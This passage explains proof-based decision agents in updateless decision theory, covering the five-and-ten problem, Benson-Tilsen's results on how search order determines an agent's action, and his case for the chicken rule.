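No way of treating action 2 is best in both worlds, because the agent has the same theorem about action 1 in each world and no theorem about action 2. Defaulting to action 2 succeeds in the first world by luck. Assuming that action 2 has utility 0 has the same effect as ignoring it only because the utility proved for action 1, which is 5, is positive.

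An agent that gives up gains nothing, but giving up is the only way of handling a missing proof that shows the designer the search was inadequate. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev's agent gives up as soon as one action has no provable utility, even if another action provably yields the highest utility possible in that world. The exhaustive agent of 2010 would take that action without needing proofs about the others.

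A limit of a few million symbols would be enough for this world, but a longer calculation would exceed that limit too. With an oracle, proof length no longer matters, and the search fails only if S has no proof at all. For any world whose payoff provably depends only on the action, some sound system prevents even this failure. It extends S with a true axiom for each action, stating the payoff that a program gets if it simply returns that action. Because the payoff depends only on the action, the extended system can prove the corresponding theorem about A(), so a descending search never needs its default.

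This shows that the default makes up for missing information about payoffs, not for a flaw in the search. It doesn't give the designer a way to choose S, since whoever writes the axioms must already know the payoffs. No single system works for every such world either, because a world can assign a low payoff to whichever action a particular agent takes.

### Why the agent cannot foresee its default

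An oracle agent takes its default action when S proves none of the statements it asks about. S can't prove that all of these statements are unprovable in S, because proving that even one is unprovable would prove S consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

For the descending agent, soundness gives the same result without Gödel's theorem. Suppose S proved that the search fails and that the agent takes action 2 by default. S would then prove that the agent does not take action 1, and therefore that action 1, if taken, yields the highest utility on the list. The search would find that theorem and succeed, so S would have proved a falsehood.

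An observer who trusts S may still predict the default. If the search has a proof limit and no oracle, S can also prove that the agent takes the default, but only with a proof too long for the agent to find, as with the 2010 agent's action. A search with neither a limit nor an oracle would never reach a default, because it never ends if it finds nothing.

### Predicting an agent from its first questions

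*UDT with known search order*, a report by Benson-Tilsen that MIRI released in October 2014, works out exactly how the search order determines the action for one class of agents. These agents reason in Peano arithmetic, which the report assumes to be sound, and have a provability oracle. An agent has finitely many actions and a list of possible utilities for each. For each action in turn, it goes through the list in order and keeps the first utility that the action provably yields. It then takes the action with the highest kept utility, choosing the higher-numbered action if there is a tie.

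A world's payoff must depend only on the agent's action, and the world must be "transparent", which means that S proves the true payoff of every action. Every search therefore ends at the true payoff or earlier, so the lists may be infinite.

Two numbers per action are enough to predict such an agent: the true payoff u and the first utility on the list, f. S always proves u for the action. If S also proves a different utility for it, S refutes the action, meaning it proves that the agent doesn't take it, and can then prove every utility for it, including f. The agent checks f first, so it keeps f in that case and u otherwise. The order of the rest of the list therefore makes no difference.

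Consider the five-and-ten problem with an agent that first asks whether action 1 yields 5 and whether action 2 yields 0.

1. Suppose S proves "A() ≠ 2". S then also proves that action 2 yields 0, so the agent keeps 0 for action 2.
2. For action 1, the agent keeps 5, which is both its first question and the true payoff.
3. The agent takes action 1, so "A() ≠ 2" is true.
4. S can carry out steps 1 to 3. By Löb's theorem, S proves "A() ≠ 2", and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5.

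With two actions, the agent takes the worse one exactly when its first question about the better one is too pessimistic. The utility in that question has to be lower than the true payoff of the worse action, and also lower than the utility in the first question about the worse action. A tie counts in favour of the action with the higher number. In the five-and-ten problem this gives:

| First question about action 1 | First question about action 2 | Action taken | Utility |
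|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

In the first row, the agent's correct first guess about action 1 helps mislead it. In the fourth row, the agent starts from 0 for both actions and succeeds only because of the tie-breaking rule. If we swap the payoffs, so that action 1 yields 10 and action 2 yields 5, the same agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

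For more than two actions, Benson-Tilsen defines a relation that he calls defeat. One action dominates another if its true payoff and the first question about it are both higher than the first question about the other. An action defeats any action it dominates, and if neither dominates, the one with the higher payoff defeats the other. Defeat is transitive, so one can find the action the agent takes by going through the actions once and keeping the winner of each comparison.

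Suppose that actions 1, 2 and 3 pay 5, 10 and 8, and that the agent's first questions about them are 6, 0 and 7. Action 1 pays less than action 2 but dominates it, because 5 and 6 are both greater than 0. Action 3 then defeats action 1, because it pays more and action 1 doesn't dominate it. Action 1's payoff of 5 is less than 7, the first question about action 3. The agent takes action 3 and gets 8, which is more than the worst payoff of 5 but less than the best payoff of 10.

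### The case for the chicken rule

A designer who doesn't know the utility of each action wants first questions that work in every transparent world. Suppose the lowest value in the first questions is f, in the question about action a, and some possible utility y is higher than f. In a world where another action yields y, that action dominates a, so the agent never takes a, however much utility a yields. Benson-Tilsen therefore concludes that every first question has to be about infinity, which is his version of the chicken rule, or about the highest possible utility if there is one.

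The proof works if payoffs have no upper limit, because action a can then always pay more than y. There are exceptions when only a few payoffs are possible. If the only payoffs are 0, 5 and 10 and there are two actions, an agent whose first questions are 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2 always gets the best payoff. To fail, it would have to miss an action that pays more than 10, or let a payoff of 5 or less beat a first question of 10. These exceptions don't change the main point that pessimistic first questions are dangerous.

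Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that in these worlds an agent could also avoid the difficulty by asking what a program that always returns the action a would get. He keeps the implications about A() because he wants to understand agents that use logical deduction to recognize copies of themselves.

He also found the chicken rule unsatisfying. The agent appears to sabotage its knowledge of itself, and it isn't clear that an agent able to rewrite its own code would keep the rule. An agent that reasons with probabilities might take any action to which it assigns probability 0, but in the framework he considered, this rule may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal. He took his result as "some small evidence" that an agent which knows every consequence of its beliefs can't avoid this kind of self-sabotage. He saw this as a reason to study agents that are uncertain about logic.

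### Agents without a fixed list of questions

Benson-Tilsen later proved a more general result, which he said made the report obsolete. In this result, the agent can be any algorithm, not only one that follows a list, as long as it gets information about the world only by querying an oracle on whether S proves "A() = a implies U() = u", for actions and utilities of its choice. It must also halt for every set of answers the oracle might give in a transparent world. A world is transparent if, for each action, S proves at least one such implication.

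For each action, the oracle's answers can take only two forms. Either S proves exactly one utility, or it refutes the action and proves them all. This leads to a way of predicting the agent:

1. Pretend that S refutes every action, so that the oracle answers "yes" to every question. Note which action the agent takes.
2. For that action only, replace the answers with the single utility that the world assigns to it. Note which action the agent takes now.
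3. Continue in this way until the agent takes an action for the second time. This is what it really does.

The agent described earlier first asks whether action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 0. If the oracle always answers "yes", the agent accepts these values and takes action 1. Replacing the answers about action 1 changes nothing, because 5 is its true payoff, so the agent takes action 1 again. The procedure ends without reaching action 2.

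An agent with the chicken rule behaves differently. If it tests action 1 first, it takes action 1 when the oracle always answers "yes". Once action 1 has its single utility, action 2 is the only action that S still seems to refute, so the agent takes action 2. Once both actions have their true payoffs, the agent compares 5 with 10 and takes action 2 again.

If the procedure ends before it tests some action, S refutes that action, and the action's payoff has played no part in the prediction. There is therefore a simple world in which the untested action has the highest payoff and the agent still doesn't take it. To do well in every such world, an agent must first follow the chicken rule, which means testing each action once while S still seems to refute it, and taking an action because S proves that the agent won't. It must then take the action with the highest payoff. The order of the tests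 can depend only on the payoffs of actions the agent has already tested.

The result assumes infinitely many possible utilities. With a finite list, the descending agent can stop visiting actions as soon as one of them yields the highest utility, without doing worse. Benson-Tilsen also left open whether an agent that fails to halt for some of the imagined answers could do equally well, as long as those answers never occur.

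His "simple" worlds are tables that assign a payoff to each action. The result shows that an agent must follow the chicken rule to do well in all of them, but not that the rule is enough in other worlds. In Fallenstein's example, where the payoff depends on what S proves about the agent, an agent that follows the rule still takes the worse action.

The result usually doesn't cover games against another oracle agent, which Benson-Tilsen called the most interesting worlds, because these worlds may not be transparent. S can't prove its own consistency, so it may be unable to prove what the opponent does, and therefore unable to prove what utility any of the agent's actions yields.
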